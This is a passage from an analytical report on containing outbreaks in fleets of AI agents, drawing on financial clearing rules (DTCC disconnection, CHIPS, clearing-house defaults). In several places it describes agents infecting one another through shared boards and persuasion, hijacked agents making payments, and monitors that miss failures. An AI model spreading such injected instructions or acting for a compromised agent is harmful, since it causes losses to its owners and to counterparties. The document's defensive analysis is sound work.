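A shared message board removes most of this protection, because every agent reads every post and one compromised agent can therefore reach all the others. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examines StockAgent, a simulated market with such a board. Even the most resistant model tested passes the outbreak threshold once there are more than ten agents. If a model becomes ten times harder to infect but the board gains ten times as many readers, R stays the same. Here the operator would do better to remove the post or close the board than to disconnect its readers.

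The same paper describes how uncompromised agents can spread what a compromised agent wrote. They read it, respond to it correctly and so amplify it. An operator that searches for compromised agents would find only the first agent.

### Dividing a fleet into compartments

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies percolation theory to a fleet of AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee are economists at the US Federal Reserve, writing in their own names. All their numbers are illustrative, not estimated from real deployments, so the results show how the quantities relate but not how large the risks are.

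In their basic model, agents have random connections, and a failure crosses each connection independently with the same probability. Call k the average number of connections multiplied by that probability. If k is below one, an outbreak reaches a negligible share of a large fleet. If it is above one, an outbreak that takes off reaches a share S, where

S = 1 − e^(−kS)

The term e^(−kS) is the chance that the failure does not spread to an agent through any of its connections. The outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet when k = 1.2 and 80% when k = 2.

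The operator can limit the damage by dividing the fleet into unconnected compartments. With k = 2 and 16 equal compartments, an outbreak that starts in one place reaches at most 5% of the fleet. This result assumes the compartments exist before the outbreak. The model does not represent time, so it does not cover an operator who cuts connections during the spread. An attacker who can plant the failure in every compartment can also get around the limit, bringing the total back to 80%.

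Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that real connections are not random, but argue that this moves the threshold without removing it. On a network as uneven as Moltbook's, the threshold would probably be lower, so a fleet with k below one could still suffer a large outbreak.

The independence assumption is more fragile. Suppose agents have two connections each and an attack has a 40% chance of crossing any one of them. Then k is 0.8 and the fleet looks safe. But if all the agents run the same model, the attack may work on either all of them or none. There is then a 40% chance that it crosses every connection, which raises k to 2 and means the outbreak can reach 80% of the fleet.

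### Persuasion as a second channel

Compartments usually separate technical access, such as passwords and shared tools, but agents can also persuade each other. A compromised agent sends a request that looks legitimate, and the recipient carries it out with its own permissions. This requires no security flaw, so better technical security does not necessarily help.

Nagaraj and Lee model persuasion as a second set of connections and show that the k values of the two channels add. In their example, the technical channel has a k of 0.8, which is safe by itself. Persuasion adds 0.4, which brings the total to 1.2, and an outbreak can then reach 31% of the fleet. If the k for persuasion alone exceeds one, technical compartments no longer cap the outbreak, however many there are.

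The addition is valid only if an agent affected through either channel then spreads the failure through both. If a persuaded agent can only persuade others, a large outbreak requires at least one channel to exceed 1 by itself, and the fleet in the example is safe. Nagaraj and Lee think the additive version usually fits shared workspaces, where the harmful action is often writing something that other agents will read. The model also assumes that the two channels are independent, although agents that share tools are probably the ones that talk to each other.

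The infection in *Share-Borne AI Virus* spread between assistants that had no access to each other's systems, which suggests that persuasion can be enough to spread an infection, although the attacker's web service helped. To contain such an infection, an operator would have to restrict whose text each agent can read. Nagaraj and Lee also suggest marking where each instruction came from and ensuring that a request from another agent never carries the authority of the recipient's owner.

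### A shared model does not average out

Disconnecting agents does little against a common-cause failure, and Nagaraj and Lee show why a larger fleet does not help either. In their model, one part of each agent's harm is independent of the other agents, and the other part is a shock, such as a bad model update, that hits every agent at once.

In the paper's example, each agent's own errors cause an average of 0.15 units of harm per period, and a shock that adds one unit per agent occurs in 3% of periods, so average harm is 0.18 units per agent. In a large fleet, the agents' own errors average out to 0.15. The shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of periods, which raises average harm in those periods from 0.15 to 0.75 units per agent, whether the fleet has two thousand agents or two million.

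The result follows quite directly from the assumption that the shock reaches everyone. That assumption is realistic for an update that a provider sends to all customers at once. It is less realistic if the provider first tries the update on a few agents, which reduces the share exposed. How much the result matters depends on how often such shocks occur and how bad they are. Nagaraj and Lee say these are the hardest numbers to estimate, since a fleet may have had one such event or none.

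Using different models also reduces that share, but perhaps not to zero. Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents with nothing in common can still fail together if they copy each other more under stress. According to them, no experiment has yet tested whether stress increases copying. In a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee that the paper cites, language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals in the same test. Models told to maximise profit, however, started to copy others when copying was profitable.

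### Harm that happens before anyone can react

For reversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee treat control as a question of timing. The operator has to detect the problem and intervene before the agent crosses a limit. In their example, a trading agent starts drifting towards its borrowing limit and will reach it in 20 seconds. A monitor checks it every tenth of a second. Each check is noisy, so the monitor needs about 35 of them to raise a reliable alarm, which takes 3.5 seconds. The operator then stops the drift well before the agent reaches the limit. A monitor that checked only once a second would need about 35 seconds, which is too late.

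Adding monitors may not improve detection. If half of the variance in each monitor's error comes from a common source, such as a log that they all read, extra monitors can reduce the combined variance by at most half, however many are added. Monitors also miss failures that don't show up in the data they record. For example, if they count a coding agent's deletions but don't record what it deletes, they will miss its move from a test copy to the live database. Missing such failures lowers coverage, and faster disconnection cannot make up for that.

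In its strongest claim, the paper proves that no monitoring or intervention while agents are running can change the probability of an irreversible action, such as a completed payment or a published secret. If such an action has a 1% chance of occurring each hour, the chance over a day is 21%, regardless of the number of monitors. Only measures taken in advance, such as removing the agent's ability to make payments, reduce that chance.

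This conclusion nearly restates its main assumption, that the action takes no time and that nothing the operator does at runtime affects how likely it is. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the operator learns of the action only after it has happened, which is reasonable for a single agent that gives no earlier sign of trouble.

When a failure is spreading, disconnecting agents can still prevent irreversible harm. In the AgentWorm experiments, the harmful action came only after a restart, so there was time to disconnect the agent first. The first irreversible action may be impossible to prevent, but it can warn the operator to disconnect other infected agents before they act. Suppose each infected agent has a 1% chance per hour of making a payment that cannot be recovered. An agent left connected for a day has a 21% chance of making the payment. If the payment network disconnects the agent 15 minutes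 after infection, that chance falls to about 0.25%.

Nagaraj and Lee accept that the result weakens if the action takes time to complete. They count a compulsory delay as prevention, because somebody has to build it in beforehand. If a payment network held large transfers from agents for an hour, disconnecting the sender within that hour could still stop a transfer.

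## How do payment and clearing systems cut off a participant and let it back?

At the main US clearing group, the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), two senior executives can disconnect a bank or broker whose computer trouble threatens DTCC's systems. The firm then has to show that it is safe to reconnect. It must provide a report from an outside security company, a signed statement from one of its own senior people, and a promise to cover certain losses, and it must pass several technical tests.

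A disconnected firm has almost no alternative provider. DTCC's Depository Trust Company (DTC) is the central depository for nearly all the shares and the corporate and municipal bonds that trade in the US. Two sister companies clear trades and have disconnection rules nearly identical to DTC's. DTCC accepts that disconnection could stop a firm from processing completed trades.

### From the first rule to the current one

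As late as October 2019, one of the sister companies let firms connect without collecting any information about their security, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2019). DTC had emergency powers for events that hit the whole market, such as a trading halt or a failed payment system, but its rules did not cover the case where one firm's connection could harm everyone else.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approved a rule for that case in October 2021. According to the Federal Register's *Order Approving the Proposed Rule Change Relating to Confidential Information*, the SEC expected the rule to help DTC stop one participant's disruption from spreading to DTC and other participants. A commenter wanted the disconnection rule to share some terms with the emergency rule. The SEC disagreed because the emergency rule covers outside events that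 affect DTC and its participants, while the disconnection rule covers faults in a participant's computers that could spread to DTC's. DTC therefore has separate powers for two problems that are close to common-cause failure and contagion.

The 2021 rule set no conditions for a firm's return. In March 2025 DTCC proposed a much longer version based on its experience of applying the first, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2025). The SEC's *Comments on DTC Rulemaking* (2025) lists one letter from DTCC and two from SIFMA, a trade association for US brokers, investment banks and asset managers, which was the only outside body to comment. DTCC revised the proposal in June, and the SEC approved it in November. PolicyRisk's summary of the approved rules, *SEC Greenlights Fixes for Wall Street System Glitches and Outages* (2025), gives the same two main figures as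 the March proposal: two hours to report a disruption and 72 hours of normal operation before returning.

| | 2021 rule | March 2025 proposal | Revised version, approved November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems covered | Faults that degrade a firm's systems, or anything that alters its traffic with DTCC | Actual or expected faults and break-ins, in any of the firm's systems | Break-ins, malfunctions and corruption, only in systems connected to DTCC |
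| Time to report | Immediately | Immediately, and within two hours | Immediately, and within two hours |
| Duty to report another firm's problem | No | Yes, if the firm knows of it | No |
| Who can order disconnection | One of six named officers | Two members of the top management committee | Two members of the top management committee |
| Board's role | Confirm, change or cancel within five business days | Receive notice and updates | Receive notice and updates |
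| Outside security report before return | Not specified | Full report | Full report or a summary |
| Normal operation before return | Not specified | 72 hours, for the firm's systems | 72 hours, for the affected systems |

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well any of this has worked. DTCC has evidently used the 2021 rule, but the new version makes all information about a major event and DTCC's response to it confidential.

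### What counts as a disruption

Before DTCC can disconnect a firm, it must find that an incident has occurred in one of the firm's systems that connects to DTCC, and that the incident has harmed DTCC's own operations or can reasonably be expected to. An incident can be unauthorised access, a malfunction or corruption of the system. A crashed payroll program would not count, because it does not connect to DTCC. DTC's *Rules, By-Laws and Organization Certificate of the Depository Trust Company* gives examples of harm that include delays, unauthorised access to DTCC's systems, leaks of confidential data and strain on its resources. These are only examples, so the executives can act on other kinds of harm too.

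SIFMA (2025) wanted the rule to cover only malicious attacks. It argued that disconnection makes sense when others have lost trust in a firm, but that a firm whose software update went wrong should not need an outside investigator to vouch for it. If every fault counted, the strict conditions for return could make an ordinary outage last longer. DTCC narrowed the definition by dropping words such as "overload" and "unavailability", but kept malfunctions in it.

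For AI agents, a rule limited to attacks would miss errors that spread without an attacker, such as AI Village's invented contact list. But SIFMA's argument suggests that the conditions for return should depend on the cause, since a hijacked agent needs a different check from one that received a bad update.

The March version also covered problems that a firm only "reasonably anticipated". SIFMA called this vague and warned that firms would send DTCC so many reports that the serious ones would be hard to spot. DTCC removed the phrase from that provision but kept it in its definition of harm to itself, so it can still disconnect a firm before its own systems are harmed.

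DTCC had another reason for changing the 2021 definition. That definition focused on whether a firm's systems were running normally, but a system can keep running normally after an intruder has compromised it. Infected AI agents can also appear to work normally, as some did in the AgentWorm experiments.

### Two hours to report

A firm has to tell DTCC about a disruption in writing immediately, and within two hours at the latest. It lists the companies affected, the type of incident, its likely effects, the systems and data involved, and when the incident began. If the disruption affects the firm's email or telephones, it must give other ways to reach the people in charge. It can write "Unknown" for anything it does not yet know.

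SIFMA asked DTCC to allow 36 hours instead of two. It argued that two hours was too short to work out what had happened, and that the deadline would take staff away from fixing the problem. It noted that federal rules give banks 36 hours to notify their regulator and that New York's rules allow 72. DTCC kept the two-hour deadline. Firms can write "Unknown" on the form, which partly addresses the complaint because they can send it mostly empty, but somebody still has to decide within two hours that there is something to report.

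The starting point of DTCC's deadline may be a bigger problem than its length. The federal and New York deadlines run from when a firm determines that an incident has occurred, but DTCC's runs from when the firm experiences the disruption. Taken literally, this means a firm that discovers a week-old intrusion has already missed the deadline. The form has separate fields for when the disruption began and when the firm discovered it, so DTCC knows the two can differ.

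The bank regulators' deadlines are also a weak comparison because DTCC has to decide what to do about a live connection. In the earlier example, where each affected agent passes a failure to two others an hour, one agent would pass the failure to four others in two hours and 72 in 36 hours. Even two hours would be too slow for many AI agents. However, DTCC can act before the firm reports a disruption if it learns about it in some other way.

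In March DTCC also wanted firms to report incidents they knew about at unrelated firms. SIFMA objected that a firm rarely has precise information about someone else's incident, and that DTCC might overreact to a poor report. DTCC dropped the requirement, saying its new definitions already covered the connections it had in mind. The change protects firms from false accusations but gives up some early warnings. In an agent network, an agent that receives a strange request may notice a problem before the sender's owner does.

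### Who can order disconnection

Under the 2021 rule, any one of six officers, including the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the general counsel, could order a disconnection alone. The management committee and the board then had to meet, the board within five business days, to confirm, change or cancel the decision. In market-wide emergencies, DTC's board decided, and an officer could step in only if the board could not meet in time. DTC let an officer act first on disconnections because they might have to happen quickly.

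The 2025 rule lets any two members of the top management committee disconnect a bank if they agree. In March 2025 the committee's ten members were the original six officers and the heads of client relations, digital assets, enterprise services and human resources. The general counsel and the head of human resources could therefore disconnect a bank without the chief information officer. The two who decide must promptly tell the rest of the committee, the board and the SEC. The board also gets an update within 45 days, or at its next scheduled meeting if that comes sooner.

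DTCC dropped the board's compulsory review because it was a burden and could complicate matters once a firm was offline. Requiring a second signature can prevent a mistake before it does damage. The old review took place up to a week later and could only correct one. But two colleagues on the same committee may share a view of the risk, and nobody outside management now has to approve the decision. The board and the SEC can still intervene after they receive notice.

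SIFMA also wanted DTCC to commit to weighing the security risk against the damage from disconnection. Cutting off a major bank could disrupt many other firms, and so could refusing to reconnect it. DTCC did not add this commitment. Its rule requires the executives to consider the risks to DTCC but does not mention harm to the firm, its customers or the rest of the market. The executives can still consider that harm, and the rule allows them to decide against disconnecting a firm, but a firm that thinks they ignored the damage to its business would find little in the rule to support its objection.

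SIFMA and the SEC also seem to disagree about what disconnection is for. In 2021 the SEC emphasised stopping a disruption from spreading. In its response to the 2025 proposal, SIFMA said other controls should already prevent contagion from a firm's systems, and gave three better reasons to disconnect: an intruder may still be inside the firm's network, confidential data sent to the firm may leak, or new transactions may add to a backlog the firm will later have to sort out. DTCC did not write these reasons into the rule. All three would also apply to a payment network dealing with a compromised shopping agent, even if the agent could not infect others.

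Two executives would be too slow to stop a failure as fast as the one in the smart-home experiment, so a comparable rule for agents would have to let software make the initial decision to cut an agent off.

### What DTCC can do to the firm

DTCC can cut all of a firm's connections, or leave them in place and stop some or all of the messages and files passing through them. It can also order the firm to take specific steps. SIFMA accepted that DTCC might reasonably tell a firm to halt a specific process, but argued that the firm usually knows best how to repair its own systems. DTCC kept the power to order steps beyond halting a process. A firm that ignores an instruction risks disciplinary action, up to the loss of DTC's services.

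DTC does not have to warn a firm before acting against it. The 2021 rule required DTC to tell a firm promptly about any action it took or intended to take. The 2025 version covers only action already taken. The change makes sense if an intruder might be reading the firm's messages, but it also removes a chance for the firm to point out a mistake.

A disconnected firm must still pay what it owes and follow DTC's other rules, even though it may have lost its usual way of sending instructions. If it cannot pay, the clearing companies need other rules to deal with its unfinished trades. The firm must also investigate the incident, give DTCC any documents it asks for unless the law forbids it, and report any new facts it finds.

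DTCC accepts no liability to the firm or its customers for losses from using the rule or deciding not to use it. This makes it easier for the executives to act on incomplete evidence, but a firm they disconnect by mistake bears the cost.

### How a firm gets back

To disconnect a firm, DTCC's executives need only reasonably judge that the incident threatens DTCC. The burden of proof then shifts to the firm, which must satisfy DTCC that the threat is over before it can return.

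The firm first hires an outside security company with experience in finance. The company reconstructs what happened, finds the root cause, and lists and rates the weaknesses. It must then confirm that the firm has fixed every weakness rated moderate or worse, and that the affected systems have since worked normally for at least 72 hours.

A director or senior manager of the firm then signs a statement confirming that the outside report is accurate as far as they know, that the firm has put the recommended short-term monitoring in place, and that the longer-term measures will follow promptly. They must also personally recommend reconnection. The firm promises to report within two hours any sign that the trouble has come back.

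The firm also has to pass tests that suit its case. These may include exchanging messages and transactions in a test environment, resending and cancelling old ones, and showing that none has changed on the way. It needs a backup way to communicate with DTCC. Cancelling and resending matter because a sudden disconnection can leave both sides unsure which transactions went through. An AI agent disconnected during a payment could face the same problem, and might pay twice if it simply resumed its task.

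Two members of DTCC's top committee then decide whether to let the firm back. They can ask for more evidence, including an inspection by a second security company. They can also waive any condition, so a firm with a simple software fault might avoid the full process, but it has no right to a waiver. The rule sets no deadline for their decision and contains no appeal procedure of its own.

SIFMA accepted that an outside report could help restore trust but did not want firms to hand it over, because it would describe their defences in detail and lawyers might spend days arguing over what to black out. SIFMA thought the signed statement should be enough. DTCC compromised by accepting a summary, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1, and Order Instituting Proceedings* (2025). The summary must cover the same points as the full report, so DTCC loses some of the supporting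 detail but still gets an outsider's conclusions.

DTCC also made it easier to find a suitable security company. The March proposal required one that specialised in financial security and had no ties to DTCC or any of its participants. SIFMA pointed out that this could rule out companies DTCC itself had hired, and that firms couldn't know which companies those were. The final rule requires the company to have experience and bars the disconnected firm, its affiliates and its service providers from filling the role.

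Before reconnecting, the firm must sign an indemnity, a promise to cover DTCC's losses, on terms that satisfy DTCC. SIFMA argued that existing contracts already dealt with this, and asked DTCC at least to specify which losses it meant and how large they could be. The final text specifies neither, and this was the only one of SIFMA's objections that won no concession. A firm losing business every hour is in a poor position to negotiate those terms.

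Parts of this process would carry over to AI agents, but 72 hours of normal operation would be weaker evidence that an agent had recovered. A payment system that has run normally for three days has probably handled most of its usual kinds of transaction, but an infected agent can behave normally until it opens a particular file, as in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. An outside examiner would have to inspect the agent's memory and shared files as well as watch it work.

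The personal statement would also have to come from the agent's owner, because an agent has no manager who could answer for a false statement. This is practical for a company with a few important agents, but less so on a service like Moltbook, where one owner may have dozens.

### Firms that connect through someone else

Many firms connect to DTCC through an affiliate or a technology company. A break-in at that company may be as dangerous to DTCC as one at the firm itself. In March DTCC tried to solve this by treating affiliates and technology companies as participants, with their own duties to report and to prove that they were safe. It argued that they often share systems with the member firm, and that disconnecting the member would usually disconnect them too.

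The simpler final rule places duties only on DTC's participants, but it treats an incident at the company that connects them as their own. Participants must report the incident, and they are responsible if the company breaks the rule. DTCC therefore does not need a contract with every supplier in the chain. Participants have a strong reason to demand quick notice from their suppliers, although SIFMA warned that some suppliers would be slow to give it.

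The arrangement is harder to apply when many firms use the same supplier. If attackers break into a technology company that connects twenty participants, all twenty must report the incident within two hours, and each may depend on that company for the facts. DTCC might have to disconnect all of them, even though their own systems weren't compromised. India faced this kind of problem in 2024, when its retail payment operator cut off a technology company that served many small banks.

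Agents have similar chains of suppliers. A shop may rent its customer-service agent from a software company, which runs it on another company's model. Under a rule like DTCC's, a payment network could hold the shop responsible for the agent without knowing who built it. But the shop might be unable to inspect the model or the software, so it could offer little more than its supplier's assurance that the fault was gone.

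### A narrower rule and an international standard

The Options Clearing Corporation (OCC), which guarantees trades on US options exchanges, adopted a security-incident rule in 2023. Until then, its only cybersecurity requirement for members was to submit a form at least every two years, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change* (2023). Members must now notify OCC of a "cyber-related disruption or intrusion" that is reasonably likely to pose an imminent threat to OCC's operations. SIFMA cited this definition as a model for DTCC. SIFMA read it as covering only malicious incidents, although a "cyber-related disruption" could presumably also be an accident.

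The clearer difference is the word "imminent". OCC's members don't have to report small problems, so OCC should receive fewer and more useful reports. But a member might also not report an intruder who has done nothing yet, the case DTCC wanted to catch. When deciding whether to disconnect a member, OCC considers whether the member has lost control of its systems and whether OCC's confidential data is at risk. To return, a member completes a checklist and attests to how it has dealt with the incident. This is quicker than DTCC's process but relies more on the member's own account.

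Both rules fit within the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures, an international standard that central banks and securities regulators issued in 2012. Under Principle 17, on operational risk, infrastructures should manage the risks that important participants and service providers pose to their operations. Under Principle 18, on access, they should offer fair and open access, with objective, risk-based criteria. They should also publish their procedures for suspending a participant that no longer meets the criteria and for arranging its orderly exit.

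The requirement for fair access limits the power to disconnect. A clearing house should not be able to use a minor security problem as an excuse to remove a firm it dislikes. DTCC's rule could lead to disputes over this because it depends heavily on what DTCC's executives find reasonable, but the SEC approves the rule in advance and is told each time DTCC uses it. A private marketplace that blocks AI agents usually writes its own terms and need not tell a regulator each time it applies them.

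The principles give much less detail on how a suspended participant should return, and DTCC had to work that part out for itself. Principle 13, on participant defaults, does call for infrastructures to test their default procedures with participants at least once a year. DTC's disconnection rule does not provide for such tests, although SIFMA reports that its own guidance on reconnection has been through several industry exercises.

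## How do clearing houses keep a removal from causing further failures?

When a member of a clearing house fails, the clearing house takes over its trades and keeps paying the parties on the other side. It covers the cost mainly from collateral the member handed over in advance. Without this, removing one participant can make others fail, because they were counting on what it owed them. DTCC requires a disconnected firm to keep paying its debts, but that doesn't help its creditors if the firm has no money.

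### How deleting one bank's payments can sink another

CHIPS is a private US network for large dollar payments. In the 1980s, its roughly 140 member banks sent each other payment messages all day, but no money moved until the evening, when each bank paid or received a single net amount. If a bank could not pay, the rules called for deleting all of that day's payments to and from it and recalculating what the other banks owed.

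Gilbert (1989), in *Payments System Risk*, describes a case with three banks. A customer of Bank A sends $25 to a customer of Bank B, and then a customer of Bank B sends $25 to a customer of Bank C. Bank A fails before the evening.

| | Evening position if all three banks settle | Evening position after CHIPS deletes Bank A's payments |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A | Pays $25 | Takes no part |
| Bank B | Pays nothing | Owes $25 |
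| Bank C | Receives $25 | Expects $25 |

Bank B has only $10 in reserve, so it cannot pay Bank C, which never dealt with Bank A. Unless the Federal Reserve lends $25 to Bank A or Bank B, CHIPS has to cancel the whole day's payments.

Bank B may only be short of cash, or it may be bankrupt. If its customer still has Bank A's $25 in the account, Bank B can reverse the credit and lose nothing. If the customer has already spent the money, Bank B may be unable to get it back, and a loss of more than $10 would bankrupt it. Banks could have avoided this risk by making customers wait until the evening for their money, but competition had made immediate access common practice, according to *The Clearing House Interbank Payments System* (Clair, 1989).

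In 1986 the economist David Humphrey simulated such a failure with real CHIPS data. He deleted a large bank's payments for one day and recalculated the other banks' positions. He counted another bank as failed if it now owed money overall and its position had worsened by at least the amount of its capital. He then deleted that bank's payments too, and repeated the process until no more banks failed. *Estimating Settlement Risk and the Potential for Contagion in Canada's Automated Clearing* (Northcott 2002) reports that in the first simulation, 37.3% of the institutions failed after the initial one, or about fifty banks in a network of 140. Clair reports that the deletions would have affected 30–40% of payment messages.

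The result may overstate the danger. Humphrey ran only three simulations, on two days of data, and did not allow banks to recover money from their customers or from the failed bank. CHIPS had never had such a failure when Clair wrote. Northcott describes a similar Italian study that removed each bank in turn on 21 days. After a major bank's default, only 0.3% of the others failed. On an average day, 4% of the banks could cause any further failure. A study of US interbank lending found that up to 3% of the remaining banks failed if creditors recovered nothing, and none did if they recovered 95%.

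CHIPS had already started to limit the damage a removal could do. Each bank limited the net payments it would accept from each other bank. CHIPS capped a bank's total net debt at 5% of the sum of the limits the others had set for it. If 100 banks each allowed it $20 million, it could owe the network no more than $100 million. When other banks became worried about a bank and lowered their limits for it, its cap fell automatically the next day. By January 1997, according to *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital*, CHIPS also had procedures to cover the simultaneous failure of its two largest participants.

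Another solution is to move the money with each payment, as the Federal Reserve's Fedwire network does. The receiving bank then loses nothing on that payment if the sender later fails. But banks need enough money during the day to make each payment in full, or a central bank willing to lend it. The IMF (1997) notes that some central banks lend this money by guaranteeing all outgoing payments, and so take on the risk that the sender fails.

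### What a clearing house does when a member fails

A clearing house handles contracts that may last for years, so it cannot settle everything at once. Suppose one trader agrees to buy oil from another in three months for $100. The clearing house replaces this contract with two, buying the oil from the seller in one and selling it to the buyer in the other. If the buyer fails when the oil is worth $90, the clearing house still owes the seller $100, so the seller is protected and the clearing house has a $10 loss to cover.

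The clearing house prepares for that loss by collecting two kinds of collateral. Variation margin is a regular payment, usually daily, for changes in price. As the oil falls from $100 to $90, the buyer pays the clearing house $10 in instalments, so only the latest fall is still unpaid when the buyer fails. Initial margin is a deposit that covers further price changes while the clearing house gets rid of the failed member's trades.

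Once a clearing house declares a member in default, it stops that member from trading. It then makes offsetting trades to reduce the risk from price changes, and sells or auctions the member's positions to other members. It also tries to move the member's clients, with their positions and collateral, to healthy members so that the clients can keep trading.

If these steps leave a loss, the clearing house usually draws on money in this order:

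1. the failed member's collateral
2. the failed member's contribution to a shared default fund
3. part of the clearing house's own capital
4. the other members' contributions to the default fund
5. extra payments that it can demand from the surviving members

The failed member pays for losses first, which discourages members from taking risks at others' expense. The clearing house then uses some of its own money before drawing on the other members', which gives its managers a reason to demand enough collateral.

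Some of this protection comes at the expense of creditors outside the clearing house. If a failed member owes the clearing house $100 and the clearing house owes the member $80 on other trades, the clearing house can cancel $80 of each debt and claim only the remaining $20. The member's other creditors then cannot share in the $80. Squire argues that this right redistributes money among creditors but also speeds up payment, which reduces the risk of further failures in a crisis. Pirrong rejects the usual claims that clearing makes the whole financial system safer.

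### Why completed payments stay completed

Settlement finality is the legal rule that nobody can reverse a completed payment, even if the payer then goes bankrupt. Without it, removing a participant could force others to return money they had already spent. Some countries once had "zero-hour" rules that cancelled the payments a firm had made since midnight on the day it went bankrupt. A 1998 European Union directive protects payments within designated settlement systems from such rules.

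Clair lists three conditions for finality: the sender cannot revoke the payment, settlement happens promptly, and the rules make clear who bears any loss. CHIPS met only the first with certainty. A sender could not withdraw a payment message, but CHIPS could delete it from the evening's settlement. The sender would still owe the money but might no longer be able to pay.

Finality protects the recipient even if the payment was a mistake. The payer can ask for the money back or go to court, but the recipient's bank can rely on the original transfer. If a hijacked AI agent made the payment, the agent's owner would initially bear the loss, and the owner may be as innocent as the recipient.

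### Lehman Brothers and Einar Aas

Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, collapsed on 15 September 2008. Early that morning it met its margin calls at the Paris arm of LCH.Clearnet, a European clearing house. At 9:15 the clearing house declared two Lehman companies in default and cut off access for Lehman and its customers, according to Financial News (2008). By 9:40 it had begun making trades to offset the risk in Lehman's interest-rate swaps, contracts to exchange one stream of interest payments for another.

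Lehman's swaps had a face value of $9 trillion, but that sum was used only to calculate interest, and the possible loss was far smaller. LCH.Clearnet (2008) counted 66,390 swaps in five currencies. Its members took turns providing traders for such an emergency, and the rules required them to help offset the risk and take part in the auctions. Eight days after the default, LCH.Clearnet (2008) announced that its exposure had fallen by more than 90%. It told Energy Risk (2010) that it eventually used about a third of Lehman's initial margin and returned the rest to the bank's administrator.

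These figures understate the difficulty for Lehman's customers, who lost access when Lehman did. Most of those who asked to move their positions had done so within days, according to Global Custodian's *LCH.Clearnet Greatly Lowers Lehman Risk Exposure*. But even a short interruption is risky for a customer who needs to sell in a falling market.

Einar Aas, a Norwegian electricity trader, traded with his own money and was a member of Nasdaq Clearing. He had bet that the gap between Nordic and German power prices would shrink. In September 2018 the gap widened in one day by about 17 times its usual daily change, and he could not pay the resulting margin call. Nasdaq declared him in default and auctioned his positions, but the loss exceeded his collateral by €114 million.

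| Source of money | Lehman's swaps at LCH, 2008 | Aas at Nasdaq Clearing, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed member's collateral | About a third used | All used |
| Clearing house's own capital | None used | €7 million |
| Other members' default fund | None used | €107 million |

Other members lost about two-thirds of the default fund because of a trader they may never have dealt with, and had to refill it within days. But none of them failed. The clearing house had spread the loss among firms that could afford it, so removing Aas did not start a chain of failures like the one in Humphrey's simulation.

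Collateral was enough for Lehman's interest-rate swaps but not for the electricity bet, even though Lehman's portfolio was vastly larger. Many banks traded swaps and could bid for Lehman's, while far fewer firms wanted a large bet on the difference between two electricity prices. Lehman's default went less smoothly at the Chicago exchange CME, which had to pay a dealer about 1.5 times the available collateral to take Lehman's interest-rate positions, according to Varma's *Lehman and the Derivative Exchanges*. CME avoided a potentially large loss only because Lehman had spare collateral for other kinds of trade. Varma asks whether CME had demanded too little collateral, the market was unusually volatile, or CME sold in a panic.

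### What other agents are counting on

AI agents can expose each other to losses in the same way as the three banks. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent orders machine parts on a marketplace. The supplier's agent accepts the order and buys steel for it from a third company. If the marketplace then disconnects the purchasing agent and deletes its order, the supplier has to pay for steel it may not need, even though its own agent worked correctly and was never infected.

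The manufacturer may still owe the money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) leaves legal responsibility for an agent's transactions with the person or institution it acts for. But the supplier may have to wait for payment or go to court. A marketplace could prevent the delay by guaranteeing the order, as a clearing house would. It would then need collateral from the manufacturer and a way to find another buyer for the parts.

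A removed agent's existing commitments need a rule similar to finality. The marketplace could honour every order it accepted before a stated moment and reject later ones. The supplier would then know at once whether to start work. Choosing the moment is harder when the agent was hijacked hours before anyone noticed, because some of the accepted orders may be the attacker's. Honouring them protects suppliers at the manufacturer's expense, while cancelling them does the reverse. If the marketplace decides case by case, nobody can rely on an order until the investigation is finished.

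An agent's half-finished tasks would be harder to hand over than swaps. A swap has written terms, and a bidder can work out its value without knowing why Lehman bought it. An agent's task may depend on instructions and partial results that exist only in the agent's memory. Gong argues that the market needs records of who authorised an agent's action, what limits applied, which counterparty the agent chose and whether that counterparty delivered. With those records, an operator could decide which tasks to finish, cancel or transfer without reading the agent's possibly infected memory.

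Delegated permissions raise a similar problem, because sub-agents may keep the right to make payments or open files after the operator stops their parent. Cancelling every permission could interrupt work for unaffected customers. When Lehman failed, clearing houses wound down the bank's own positions but moved client accounts to other members, according to CCP Global's *The Lehman Case*. A platform could separate agents' permissions in this way only if it had recorded beforehand which permissions served which customer.

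The operator also needs a substitute agent ready to take over. At LCH, members' traders filled this role. For AI agents, the substitute should probably run on a different model, or it may have the same fault. It should also start from checked records rather than the old agent's full history, which could lead it to continue the failure. A rarely used substitute may itself fail, so the operator would have to test it regularly.

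Removals are easier to manage when actions can be reversed. An operator can delete a draft email or cancel a hotel booking while cancellation is free, much as Bank B could reverse a credit that its customer had not spent. A platform could require agents to keep important actions provisional for a time. But the experience of CHIPS suggests that this would be hard to maintain. Banks could have made customers wait, but competition pushed them not to. Shopping agents that make buyers wait would face the same pressure.

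Limits like those on CHIPS would be simpler to enforce. A marketplace could cap the total value of an agent's unfinished orders, and lower the cap when other participants became less willing to deal with it. Removing the agent would then disrupt a smaller value of orders, although a firm with many agents could get around a cap that applied to each agent separately.

### Is there any capital for agent risk?

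Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing can do for AI agents what capital does for banks. Capital is a reserve of money that absorbs losses. It works because each extra dollar covers exactly one more dollar of loss, wherever the loss comes from. In the notation they use, X is a bank's uncertain financial position and ρ(X) is the capital it needs. If the bank adds an amount m, the remaining requirement falls by that amount:

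ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m

They give three reasons why agents have no equivalent. First, agents cause different kinds of harm, such as a leaked customer record or a broken rule, and there is no accepted way to convert these into dollars. Second, the protections against such harm are not interchangeable. Extra human reviewers cannot restore a deleted file, and a backup cannot stop a payment. Third, the effect of each protection is uncertain, so one more unit of it does not remove a fixed amount of harm.

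Their third reason is that some harm is irreversible. They model the severity of a harmful action as the size of the harm multiplied by (1 − ψ), where ψ is the chance that somebody detects the harm in time and repairs it. If people detect 90% of harmful actions in time and can repair 80% of those, ψ is 0.72 and 28% of the harm remains. If nobody can repair the harm, ψ is zero however good detection is, and only prevention can reduce the harm.

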